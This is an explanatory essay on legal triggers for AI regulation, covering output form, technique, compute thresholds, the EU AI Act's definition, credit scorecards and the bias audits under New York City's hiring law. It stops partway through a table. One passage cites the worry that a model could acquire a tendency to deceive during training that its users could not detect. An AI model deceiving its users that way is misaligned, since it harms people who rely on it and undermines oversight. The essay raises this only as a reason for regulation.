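# Regulating AI by the Form of Its Output

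## What makes a rule apply to an AI system

Any law about artificial intelligence has to define which systems it governs, and laws commonly do this by the form of a system's output. New York City's hiring law, for instance, covers certain software that issues a score, classification or recommendation about a job applicant. Under this approach, a company that runs a scoring tool has certain duties because the tool produces scores, regardless of how it works internally. Other laws define the systems they cover by how engineers built them, how much computing power went into them, what they can do, or what they are used for.

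A law's trigger determines whether the law applies, and its substance is the duties it then imposes. A legislature can change one without changing the other. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) separates the two and shows how freely they can be combined. For example, a law could cover a company because it has trained one very large model, then require it to vet its staff or guard its trade secrets, duties that don't concern any particular model. Arguments about AI law often confuse trigger and substance. People who complain that an audit is too expensive are objecting to a duty, so a cheaper audit would resolve their complaint. It would not resolve a complaint that the law covers spreadsheets, because that is an objection to the trigger.

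### Predictive models, general-purpose models and agents

Suppose an employer with 2,000 applications for 40 posts buys a tool that scores each applicant from 0 to 100. The vendor built it from records of past applicants, which pair inputs (years of experience, qualifications, test results) with a known outcome, such as whether the person was still in the job a year later. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the known outcomes as closely as possible, in the hope that it will predict about as well for new applicants. Engineers call this supervised learning, and the result is a predictive model, which takes fixed kinds of input and produces one of a fixed set of outputs. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) calls such systems task-specific, because somebody chose the task before training began.

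The developer of a general-purpose model starts without such a task. Language models are usually trained by self-supervision, in which the developer hides words in a huge body of text and trains the model to fill them in, so the text supplies both the questions and the answers. The model develops an internal representation of language that is useful for tasks nobody trained it to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives summarising text, generating images and writing computer code as examples. The model's output is open-ended. The hiring tool has 101 possible outputs, while a language model that picks each token (a word or a piece of one) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible replies of a hundred tokens, too many for anyone drafting a rule to list in advance.

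The form of an output is weak evidence of what produced it, because scores do not always come from predictive models. An employer can ask a chatbot to rate an applicant from 0 to 100, and it will reply with a number. Wang and colleagues still count a general-purpose model as general-purpose after someone has tuned it for prediction. They also mention BERT, a language model built by self-supervision that does not write fluent text.

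An agent is even less like the scoring tool, because its output is often an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent as an AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and interacts with its environment, with little or no human oversight. It also distinguishes the model, which it treats as the engine, from the system, which adds components such as a user interface and content filters. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives sending emails, executing transactions and modifying databases as examples of agents' actions, and notes that the European Union's AI Act contains no legal definition of an agent. An agent working for the employer could search for candidates, write to them, book interviews and send rejections without producing a score at any point.

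Training also has a size, which developers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. This is a total count, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take a little over 3,000 years to reach it, and 30,000 such chips running at full speed would take about 39 days.

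### Five descriptions of one hiring tool

With these terms in hand, the employer's tool has at least five descriptions, and a legislature could hang a law on any of them.

| Kind of trigger | Coverage turns on | The applicant-scoring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Output-form trigger | the kind of thing the system emits | it emits a score from 0 to 100 |
| Technique trigger | how its makers built it | supervised machine learning on past applicants |
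| Compute threshold | the FLOP that went into training | so few that an office computer could manage them |
| Capability trigger | what the model is able to do, whether or not it has done it | it can rate people for a job, and nothing else |
| Use trigger | the purpose the system serves | hiring |

If the employer replaces the tool with a general-purpose model that writes a paragraph about each applicant, the use stays the same, because the same people are competing for the same posts and the same manager reads the result. Every other row of the table changes. A law that covers only systems that produce scores no longer applies, while a law based on compute or capability may now apply.

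This list is one way to divide the subject. Schuett (2023), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, sorts the causes of risk into how a system is made, what it is used for and what it can do, with no separate category for the form of output. The power to make a decision, rather than a suggestion that a human accepts or rejects, falls under capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer to regulate the company instead of the system, with a trigger such as more than $1 billion a year of spending on advanced AI research and development. Capability triggers can be relative. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, so a model can drop out of the class without changing. According to the same paper, thresholds of compute, revenue or spending are more common in regulation.

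They are more common partly because of timing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of the state's governor, uses "determination time" to mean when a quantity first becomes measurable. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when budgeting for it. Test results are available only after development, and the effect on the public can be measured only after release. The choice of trigger therefore limits which duties a law can usefully impose. A duty to handle training data with care comes too late if the developer learns only after release that the law covers its model.

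### Catching too much and too little

A trigger is over-inclusive when it covers cases that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive when it omits cases that should be regulated to serve that purpose. Schuett links over-inclusiveness to the principle of proportionality in European law and under-inclusiveness to effectiveness. Judging whether a trigger has either fault requires first stating the law's purpose.

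A law meant to stop software from unfairly rejecting job applicants might apply to "any system that issues a score". That trigger would cover a program that grades the readability of the employer's job advertisements but miss a general-purpose model that writes "capable, but the gap in her employment is a worry". A single trigger can easily cover too much and too little at once, and the other kinds of trigger are no better in this respect. A law on reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system through rewards, would cover programs that play board games. A law on machines able to manipulate physical objects would, as Schuett notes, treat an industrial robot and a vending machine alike. Wang and colleagues say compute thresholds could cover climate models and miss cheap bots that spread misinformation.

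Rules triggered by how an AI system is used fit the purpose of most laws, but it is hard to say where a use begins and ends. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and users (other than small businesses) of AI systems that made decisions with a "material impact" on a person's access to things like jobs and loans. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are critics of this kind of law, read its definition of a decision as covering the small choices that lead up to the final one. On that reading, an employer who advertised a job on social media, where an algorithm selects who sees the post, might have owed an impact assessment for the advertisement. Perhaps an employer who used a chatbot to help write the job description would have owed one too. A court might have read the bill more narrowly, but employers would not have known until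 it ruled.

### Bright lines and judgment

Rules normally have faults like these. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalisation that officials follow even where it serves its own purpose badly. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is a proxy for responsible driving, and it applies to everyone even though some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and some forty-year-olds drive badly. The alternative is to give officials the purpose itself. A police officer is applying a rule if she may ticket anyone driving above 55 miles an hour, and a standard if she is told only to "ensure safe driving" and must work out what that requires in each case. Schauer treats rules and standards as ends of a continuum.

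*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) compares the costs of the two approaches. Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to settle their content before anyone acts. Standards cost more to apply, because people have to predict what a standard will mean and a judge has to decide afterwards. When people can find out cheaply what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it. There is therefore an especially strong case for making a law's trigger a rule, since every company in an industry must work out whether the law covers it, including the companies it does not cover. The typical bright line in AI law is a threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* defines as a quantity compared with a fixed value. Its examples from other fields include the $250 billion in assets above which an American bank faces extra scrutiny.

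A bright-line rule can be detailed. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided, and a rule can have as many conditions as its drafters choose to write. Schuett favours combining conditions, and offers the example of a regulation on facial recognition systems that use supervised learning and are used for law enforcement. Each added condition excludes some cases that nobody meant to regulate but also gives companies another way to avoid the rule, so adding conditions tends to replace over-inclusion with under-inclusion.

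That exchange may be a bad one. Schauer points out that one fault is easier to repair than the other. If a restaurant's sign reads "No dogs allowed", an official who lets in a guide dog seems to take a modest liberty, but one who applies the sign to bears and pigs seems closer to making new law. He adds that this contrast depends on a view about which official errors are worse. If the contrast holds for AI, a regulator can quietly excuse the program that grades job advertisements, but will struggle to extend a law about scores to a paragraph of prose.

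### Duties that assume a known task

Wang and colleagues argue that the duties work less well on systems that produce paragraphs than on those that produce scores, because policymakers spent a decade designing audits and impact assessments around task-specific systems. Three properties of those systems made the duties workable. In the case of the hiring tool, an evaluator knows what the tool is supposed to predict. The evaluator can also limit the test to job applications, since the tool will never receive anything else. And another evaluator with the same data and the same measure can reproduce the result. The standard procedure is to hold back some of the past applicants from training, run the tool on them, and compare its predictions with what happened.

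None of this applies to a general-purpose model considered by itself. It is trained to predict words, which is not what people use it for. Evaluators rely instead on sets of test questions about reasoning or language, but the results are often only weakly related to performance in a real job. They also change with the wording of the instructions and with any later tuning.

Legislators have sometimes broadened the definition that triggers a rule without noticing that the rule's duties don't fit the systems they added. Wang and colleagues cite a New Mexico bill, HB 60, whose definition of AI covers systems that generate "content" as well as decisions, predictions and recommendations. The bill would also have required disclosure of who owns the datasets and which "factors in the data" led to an output. A vendor can provide that information for a tool with twenty inputs, but it is hard to say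 what such a disclosure would look like for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

However, the argument is about models, and it weakens once someone uses a model for a particular job. An employer who uses a chatbot to score applicants has supplied the missing task and can test the chatbot on the same held-back records. Wang and colleagues accept this, so they want regulators to focus mainly on applications and consequences. Cases remain difficult when the use is clear but the output is still prose or a series of actions, with no single number to compare.

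### Before and after the output

There is a strong intuition that legal duties should depend on a system's output, including its form, because AI systems affect people through what they emit. A rejection affects an applicant directly, while the vendor's training method and electricity use do not, and a score that no one acts on has not harmed her. Outsiders can also often collect and examine outputs without the vendor's help.

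The opposite intuition starts from dangers that cause harm before there is any output to examine, or with the first output. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that guards a powerful algorithm carelessly and loses it to a foreign government. They also worry that a model could acquire a tendency to deceive during training, which its users might fall victim to and would be poorly placed to detect. Even Wang and colleagues, who distrust rules about technology as such, allow them under three conditions: rules on uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical; the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the rule exceed its costs. Their example is nuclear safety, where nobody proposes relying on liability after contamination has occurred.

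The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may impose measures that fail or do harm, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. The dilemma is mild for the hiring tool, because an auditor can study its thousands of scores and the employer can reconsider at least some of the people it turned away. A stolen algorithm or an engineered pathogen provides no similar series of small errors to learn from, so the case for applying a rule only after a system produces output is weakest there.

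## Definitions based on technique

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, uses a single definition of an AI system throughout. The European Commission's original proposal, published in April 2021, defined an AI system as software that could generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions, and that was developed using at least one technique listed in Annex I. The list covered machine learning, approaches based on logic or encoded knowledge (such as expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists), statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

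Critics found the list both too broad and too rigid. Plenty of ordinary software uses statistics or search, and a list from 2021 would miss later techniques unless officials kept adding to it. Schuett pointed out that the output condition seemed to have no effect. Annex I and the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit scoring, together determined what the strictest rules covered.

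The Council and the Parliament, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, both deleted Annex I. The Council, which represents national governments, still required a system to use machine learning or an approach based on logic or knowledge. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) notes that the Council's draft named logistic regression, a statistical method common in lending, as a form of machine learning. The Parliament's version named no techniques and stayed close to a definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The final Article 3(1) also names no techniques, and its test is whether a system "infers" how to generate its outputs. The techniques appear instead in Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble.

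### The elements of Article 3(1)

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides the definition into seven elements. The Commission approved a draft in February 2025 and adopted it that July. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

| Element | The Commission's reading | What it excludes |
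|---|---|---|
| machine-based | any computing hardware and software, even quantum or biological | work that people do without a machine |
| varying levels of autonomy | some independence from human involvement | tools that people operate entirely by hand |
| may exhibit adaptiveness | optional, because of the word "may" | nothing |
| explicit or implicit objectives | goals that a developer encodes, or that one can deduce from the system's behaviour | almost nothing |
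| infers how to generate outputs | the makers used machine learning, or logic- and knowledge-based techniques | rules that people alone wrote, and some simple statistics |
| outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | four broad categories | almost nothing |
| can influence physical or virtual environments | includes effects on data flows and other software | almost nothing |

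The list of outputs is open-ended because it begins with "such as", and even without those words its four categories are broad enough to cover ordinary software. A payroll program decides how much to pay each employee, and a thermostat decides when to turn on the heating. The Commission acknowledges that software has made predictions for decades and that systems without AI can make recommendations. It still calls the type of output central to understanding what a system does, but says AI outputs differ from others in being more nuanced and reflecting more complex patterns. Those are differences of quality, and a vendor could not use them to tell whether the Act covers a product. The definition therefore relies on inference to separate AI from other software.

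The OECD treated its own list in much the same way. Its 2019 definition mentioned predictions, recommendations and decisions, and in 2023 it added "content" to make clear that its principles applied to generative AI. It described content as technically a subset of the other three. One reason to think so, which the Commission gives, is that a text can be regarded as a sequence of predictions or decisions, one for each token. On this view, adding "content" clarified the definition without extending it to any new systems. A New York bill, A6453-B, kept the older list of three, although Wang and colleagues observe that its provisions on the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) are clearly aimed at generative systems. If the OECD is right, the bill's definition covers those systems anyway.

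### Simple systems that the Commission leaves out

Recital 12 excludes systems that run only on rules written by people. The Commission goes further and also excludes some systems that it accepts can infer "in a narrow manner". It puts the exclusions in four groups:

- **Mathematical optimisation**, such as machine learning that speeds up a physics simulation or allocates a satellite's bandwidth.
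- **Basic data processing**, such as a database query, an ordinary spreadsheet or a dashboard of sales figures.
- **Classical heuristics**, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by a fixed formula.
- **Simple prediction**, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

Few people would want a risk assessment for any of these, but the Commission's reasons for excluding them are hard to apply to other cases. The Commission writes that certain optimisation methods "have the capacity to infer" but do not go beyond basic data processing, whereas under Recital 12 the capacity to infer does go beyond it. The Commission also treats many years of established use as a sign that a method is basic. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties replies that a system's age should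 be irrelevant. The chess program is also a difficult case, because the Commission elsewhere lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI.

In *The AI system Definition under the AI Act, a New Nomen Rosae?*, Rossi, Gennari and colleagues applied the Act's definition to robotic knees and ankles. They concluded that a rule that detects contact with the ground when a signal passes a user-set threshold falls outside the definition. As an example of a system that derives a model from data, they gave a classifier trained on recordings of people walking. But they warned that most control algorithms infer something, and that the Commission's account of basic data processing is circular because it excludes systems from the definition of AI on the grounds that they use no AI techniques.

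Most of the argument has been about regression, because lenders depend on it. EBF's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) says credit scores come mostly from traditional statistical techniques such as logistic regression and decision trees. Bertuzzi's *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (2025) reported that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed the guidelines. The resulting passage excludes systems that accelerate or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression". This wording could exempt regression itself, or only software that makes regression run faster.

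Rossi and colleagues read it the first way and saw no difficulty. So did Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), which expected it to take many systems for consumer credit and insurance out of the Act. ICCL reads it the second way and concludes that regression is covered when it helps to decide who receives a public benefit. By April 2026 German banks and insurers had heard indications that the Commission's AI Office might be changing its position. In the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), they argue that a stand-alone regression is traceable and reproducible and that financial supervisors already oversee it, so only systems whose logic is adaptive or hard to trace should count as AI. These would be good reasons for lighter duties, but they are less convincing as a reading of Article 3(1),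 which makes adaptiveness optional and does not mention traceability.

In Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, lawyers at Linklaters suggest that the grey area may not matter much in practice, because the Act imposes heavy duties on a few uses and the technology behind those uses will often clearly be AI. Credit scoring is the obvious exception, because the Act lists it as high-risk and lenders often use very simple methods for it.

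### Two scorecards with the same points

Suppose a lender starts every loan applicant at 600 points and then adds or subtracts points using a scorecard from Poretschkin. An applicant gains 8 points for never having been 30 to 59 days late with a payment, loses 13 for having been late once, and loses 29 for having been late two or more times. A monthly income between 7,000 and 10,000 adds 3 points. An applicant with that income and one such late payment therefore scores 600 − 13 + 3 = 590.

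A loan officer could have written this card from experience. A statistician could also have arrived at it by logistic regression, which fixes the form of the calculation in advance:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here p is the probability that the applicant repays, x₁ and x₂ encode the late payments and the income, and training sets the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b to the values that best fit the records of past borrowers. Because z is the natural logarithm of the odds of repayment, multiplying it by 20/ln 2 (about 28.9) gives a scale on which each additional 20 points doubles those odds. The statistician rounds the results and prints the card. If the rounded numbers match the loan officer's, the two cards give every applicant the same score.

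| Definition | Hand-written card | Regression card |
|---|---|---|
| any system that issues a score | covered | covered |
| any system used for lending | covered | covered |
| the 2021 proposal with Annex I | covered only if it counts as an expert system | covered as a statistical approach |
| Article 3(1), if regression is too basic | probably not covered | not covered |
| Article 3(1), if fitting numbers to data is inference | probably not covered | covered |
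| the OECD's explanation of "infer" | arguably covered | covered |

The last row differs because the OECD describes inference as computing an output by passing an input through a model, which happens when someone uses the system, while the Commission looks mainly at how the system was built. The word "probably" is there because a points card is a very small expert system, and the Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI even though human specialists supplied their rules. The German banks, however, list classical expert systems as outside the definition.

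Whether it is defensible to treat the two cards differently depends on the duty. The regression's training data may have come from a period when the lender turned down good applicants from one district, and a duty to check training data would cover this. The loan officer may have had the same prejudice, but that card has no training data, so an inspector would have to look for the prejudice in the card itself. For a duty to explain a refusal, or to compare how the card treats men and women, the card's origin is irrelevant because the applicant has the same 590 points either way.

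Real scorecards are harder to sort than these two. Poretschkin grades systems by how much the data shape them. At level 0, people write everything. At level 1, the data determine the numbers in a fixed formula, as in plain logistic regression, and at level 2 they also select among options that people have listed. At level 3, the data determine the structure itself, as when an algorithm grows a decision tree, and at level 4, which includes large language models, they also determine how the system represents its inputs. The difference between selecting options and building a structure can be just the number of options. If an algorithm may cut a scale of 0 to 100 at one whole number, there are 99 possible cuts, and a person could list them all. If it may make 50 cuts, there are about 5 × 10^28 combinations, too many to list.

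Poretschkin then built two scorecards from the same public records of 150,000 borrowers. For the first, a decision tree divided each variable into bands and an automatic procedure selected the variables. For the second, people did both by hand. Both cards used logistic regression for the final step. On a standard measure of how well a score ranks borrowers (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), the first card scored 0.8517 and the second 0.8502. For late payments, the two cards used the same bands and almost the same points. The first card is at level 3 and the second at level 1, so if regression is too basic to be AI, only the first is an AI system. This contrast slightly overstates the difference between the cards, because the people who chose the second card's bands were looking at tables of past default rates.

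### The case against technique triggers

Schuett says legal definitions should avoid over- and under-inclusion and also be precise, understandable, practical to apply and flexible enough to survive technical change. Many definitions of AI are imprecise because they refer to human intelligence, which is itself disputed. Definitions based on technique are more precise and practical, but they still cover too much and too little, and nobody knows whether engineers will keep using today's techniques. The dispute over regression comes from the imprecise word "infers", not from naming techniques. Logistic regression on past loans is plainly supervised learning, so a law that named supervised learning would clearly have covered it, which is not the answer the banks hoped for.

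Casey and Lemley, in *You Might Be a Robot* (2019), object to defining the technology at all. In a passage that Schuett quotes, they say the law need not decide whether a car with some autonomous features is a robot: "What we actually need are rules that regulate unsafe driving behavior." The equivalent for the lender would be a rule about unfair lending, which would apply to both cards and to a loan officer who used neither.

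A technique trigger also rewards people for switching techniques. Burk (2016) calls the result "perverse innovation", meaning inventions that satisfy the text of a rule while defeating its purpose. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with the EU's rules on genetically modified crops, which target recombinant DNA technology, the direct splicing of genes. Seed producers turned to mutagenesis, exposing plants to radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful random mutations. The resulting crops can have the same commercial traits and may carry equal or greater risks for food safety and the environment. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the same crops as an example of "avoision", conduct that follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose.

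Breeders had used radiation for decades before the EU had rules on genetically modified organisms, and the EU's directive exempts mutagenesis by name. In 2018 the Court of Justice limited the exemption to methods with a long safety record. So lawmakers exempted at least some of these crops deliberately, for a reason similar to the one the Commission now gives for excluding old statistical methods.

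A lender could change technique much more easily than a seed producer. If regression is too basic to be AI, the lender could avoid the definition by letting an analyst choose the bands, and Poretschkin's figures suggest that this would barely reduce accuracy. It isn't obvious that regulators should object, since a person would at least have looked at every band on the card, which the automatic procedure does not guarantee. But the lender would also escape all the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, including those unrelated to who chose the bands.

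### When a technical trigger is justified

Wang and colleagues accept the objection about loopholes but still support technical triggers in some cases. Regulators can verify these triggers easily, apply them the same way to every company, and act before anyone has built or released a harmful system. The three conditions are meant to limit the triggers to cases where these advantages matter most.

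The first condition is that rules about uses and consequences are impractical. It is meant for catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic, where there is little past data for estimating the probability.

The second is a severe and plausible harm that comes from the technology itself. Their example is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent, which image generators produce immediately, cheaply and in quantity. They suggest requiring generators to have filters against it, though they admit that people have found ways around existing ones. A filter requirement is a technical duty, but a law could define which systems it covers solely by what they output.

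Facial recognition illustrates the third condition, that a rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Some American state and local governments have banned its use, and supporters of the bans argue that wrongful arrests and the loss of privacy outweigh any gain in security. Wang and colleagues add that regulators should plan from the start to revise any technical trigger, since even supporters of compute thresholds expect the thresholds to become outdated.

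The scorecards fail the first two conditions. A rule about lending can cover both of them regardless of how they were made, and a refusal does the applicant the same harm whichever card produced it. The AI Act does not rely on technique alone, and neither does New York City's hiring law, which joins a clause about technique to its list of outputs. The Act's high-risk duties apply only to listed uses, and the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The inference test therefore exempts simple software from duties in uses that the legislature has already identified as dangerous. That is harmless where simple software does only minor jobs, but in credit scoring it can exempt the main tool lenders use. Lawmakers could prevent that by applying the credit rules to any automated score, however the lender produced it.

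## Scores, classifications and recommendations in New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 defines the tools it covers by their output, such as a score, but also by the technique that produces it and how an employer uses it. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began to enforce it in July 2023. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

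Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), a tool is a computational process that meets three conditions. It must derive from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence", it must issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation", and the employer must use that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". All three phrases are vague, so DCWP defined them in a rule, which it drafted in September 2022, redrafted that December and finalized in April 2023.

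### The definition clause by clause

The statute's list of techniques could cover almost any software, since even averaging three test marks could count as data analytics. DCWP's rule narrows the list with two requirements. The technique must generate a prediction, such as a candidate's likelihood of success, or a classification, such as assigning a candidate to a group based on skills. A computer must also, "at least in part", identify the inputs, their relative importance and any other parameters to make the result more accurate.

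A scorecard that a recruiter wrote by hand therefore falls outside the law, even if the recruiter chose the weights to keep women out. A regression is covered if software selected the variables and fitted the weights. It is less clear whether the law covers a model for which people chose every variable and the computer only fitted the weights, as with the second of Poretschkin's two credit scorecards, because the computer then identified none of the inputs. Nothing in the rule requires a neural network, although Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, read the clause as limiting the law to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. They are right that the clause excludes weights set by hand.

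Both drafts would also have covered a model only if its makers refined it through cross-validation or with separate training and testing data, both of which mean testing it on held-back records. This condition would have exempted a vendor careless enough to fit a model to all its records and never test it. DCWP dropped the condition from the final rule.

The rule defines "simplified output" as a prediction or classification of the kind in the technique clause, so the two clauses overlap heavily. Such an output may take the form of:

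- **a score**, such as a rating of a candidate's technical skills
- **a tag or category**, such as a label based on key words in a résumé
- **a recommendation**, such as whether to interview someone
- **a ranking**, such as a list ordered by how well cover letters match the job description

The rule excludes the output of "analytical tools that translate or transcribe existing text", such as software that converts a résumé from a PDF or transcribes a recorded interview. This is probably because a transcript repeats what the applicant said and adds no judgment. A transcription tool that made more errors with some accents than others could still keep people from being hired, but the law would apply only to a later tool that scored the transcript. The rule neither lists prose summaries of résumés among the covered outputs nor excludes them.

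DCWP considers an output to "substantially assist or replace" a decision only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including a person's decision. The first draft said "overrule or modify", but DCWP cut "or modify" in December 2022.

The second way compares the weight of the tool's score with that of each other criterion and sets no minimum. If an employer gives the score 21% of the weight and four other criteria 19.75% each, the law covers the tool. If the score has 45% and the interview 46%, the law does not cover it, although the score counts for more than twice as much as in the first case. Few employers write such weights down, and a manager who reads a score next to a résumé may not know which counted for more. A law-firm analysis in the National Law Review concluded that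 the law probably covers a tool only if its output is the most significant factor or the only one.

Whether the law applies also depends on the stage of hiring. Early screening counts as an employment decision, so an employer that lets a tool choose whom to interview needs an audit even if people make every final choice. But a "candidate" is someone who has applied for a specific position. In guidance from June 2023, DCWP says the law does not apply when an employer uses a tool to scan a bank of résumés or invite people to apply. An employer could therefore use an unaudited tool to pick 500 people from a million profiles, and would need an audit only if it used the tool to rank those people after they applied.

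### From output to impact ratio

The annual audit explains why the law names scores and classifications, because an auditor needs something to count. For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the rule gives these formulas:

selection rate = people in a group whom the tool selects ÷ people in the group who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

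For a tool that gives scores, a scoring rate replaces the selection rate:

scoring rate = people in a group who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ people in the group

impact ratio = the group's scoring rate ÷ the highest scoring rate of any group

The auditor makes these calculations for each sex, for each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and for each of the 14 combinations of the two. The auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

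Suppose the employer with 2,000 applications received 1,200 from men and 800 from women. The tool marks each applicant "interview" or "reject", and it selects 150 men and 50 women for interview. The selection rates are 150/1,200 = 12.5% and 50/800 = 6.25%, so the women's impact ratio is 6.25/12.5 = 0.5. American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows the employer to publish the 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

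Now suppose the vendor removes the two labels and sells the same model as a scoring tool. The employer invites the 200 people with the highest scores, who are the same 150 men and 50 women. The auditor now counts the people who scored above the median, 600 men and 380 women. The scoring rates are 50% for men (600/1,200) and 47.5% for women (380/800), so the impact ratio is 0.95. Nothing has changed for any applicant, but the published ratio has risen from 0.5 to 0.95 because the men's advantage is near the top of the scale, far from the median.

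In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) call the median an unrealistic cut-off because employers set their own. They recommend measuring disparities at every point on the scale. DCWP's calculations are only a minimum, so an auditor can add the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off, but a vendor whose ratio looks good at the median has little reason to pay for this.

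The median replaced a worse method, the first draft's comparison of average scores. In DCWP's example, white men averaged 86 and Hispanic men 76, a ratio of 0.884. A vendor could have raised that ratio to 176/186 = 0.946 by adding 100 points to every score, without changing anyone's rank. A rate based on the median depends only on rank. Small groups remain a problem under either method. In the final rule's example of a tool that scores "culture fit", three of the 12 Asian women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. If five had scored above it, the ratio would have been 0.56.

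The scoring formula requires a median score, so it cannot apply to a tool that writes prose about applicants. The selection formula could apply, because it requires only a list of who applied and who moved forward, which an employer has whatever the tool produces. The audit is therefore a better reason to include scores in the definition than to leave other outputs out.

### What researchers found

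About four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the audits as a job seeker would, for the paper *Null Compliance*. The students searched the websites and job-board profiles of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell University graduates, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

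The researchers coined the term "null compliance" because these figures can't be read as a compliance rate. Only the employer knows whether it has a tool and how much weight it gives the output, so someone who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or didn't have to publish one. The researchers also wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had avoided using them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some other employers had stopped using the tools.

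Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, and by early November 2024 they had found 116 audits, one for each combination of tool and position, in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applications. The gap is suspicious but not conclusive, because some of that software may only store documents and some of the companies may not be hiring in New York City.

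The audit results are also hard to interpret. Wright and colleagues counted nine impact ratios below 0.8 out of 386, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Much of the difference arises because the first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits. A full audit can contain 23 ratios, so a small share of low ones can be spread over many audits. Employers may also withhold bad results. Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, had impact ratios below 0.8, and that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

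Missing data could change many of the published ratios. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several the applicants without records far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could matter by assuming that every applicant with missing data belonged to one group. If *a* people in that group applied, *s* of them were selected, and *x* applicants have missing data, then the group's true selection rate lies between

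s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Another 25 applicants did not give their sex. If all 25 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/125 = 32% to 65/125 = 52%, depending on how many of them were selected. Dividing by the men's 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.64 and 1.04. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the study could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others, 28% would be.

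Other audits provide little information about the tool. An employer with too few records may use test data, as 16% of the reports did. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and random scores tend to look fair whatever the real tool does. Employers may also pool their records, so an employer's published audit can be based almost entirely on other companies' applicants. In addition, 54% of audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's formula.

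### Failures of the trigger and failures of enforcement

Pooled data and a misleading median are faults in the audit duty, and a better audit would fix them without changing the definition. Audits could be scarce because of the trigger, if the law does not cover most hiring tools, or because of enforcement, if it covers them and employers ignore it. Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why a search might find nothing, and they divide as follows.

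| Possible reason | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | none |
| The employer has never heard of the law | enforcement |
| The employer has decided that its tool is outside the law | trigger if the employer is right, enforcement if it is wrong |
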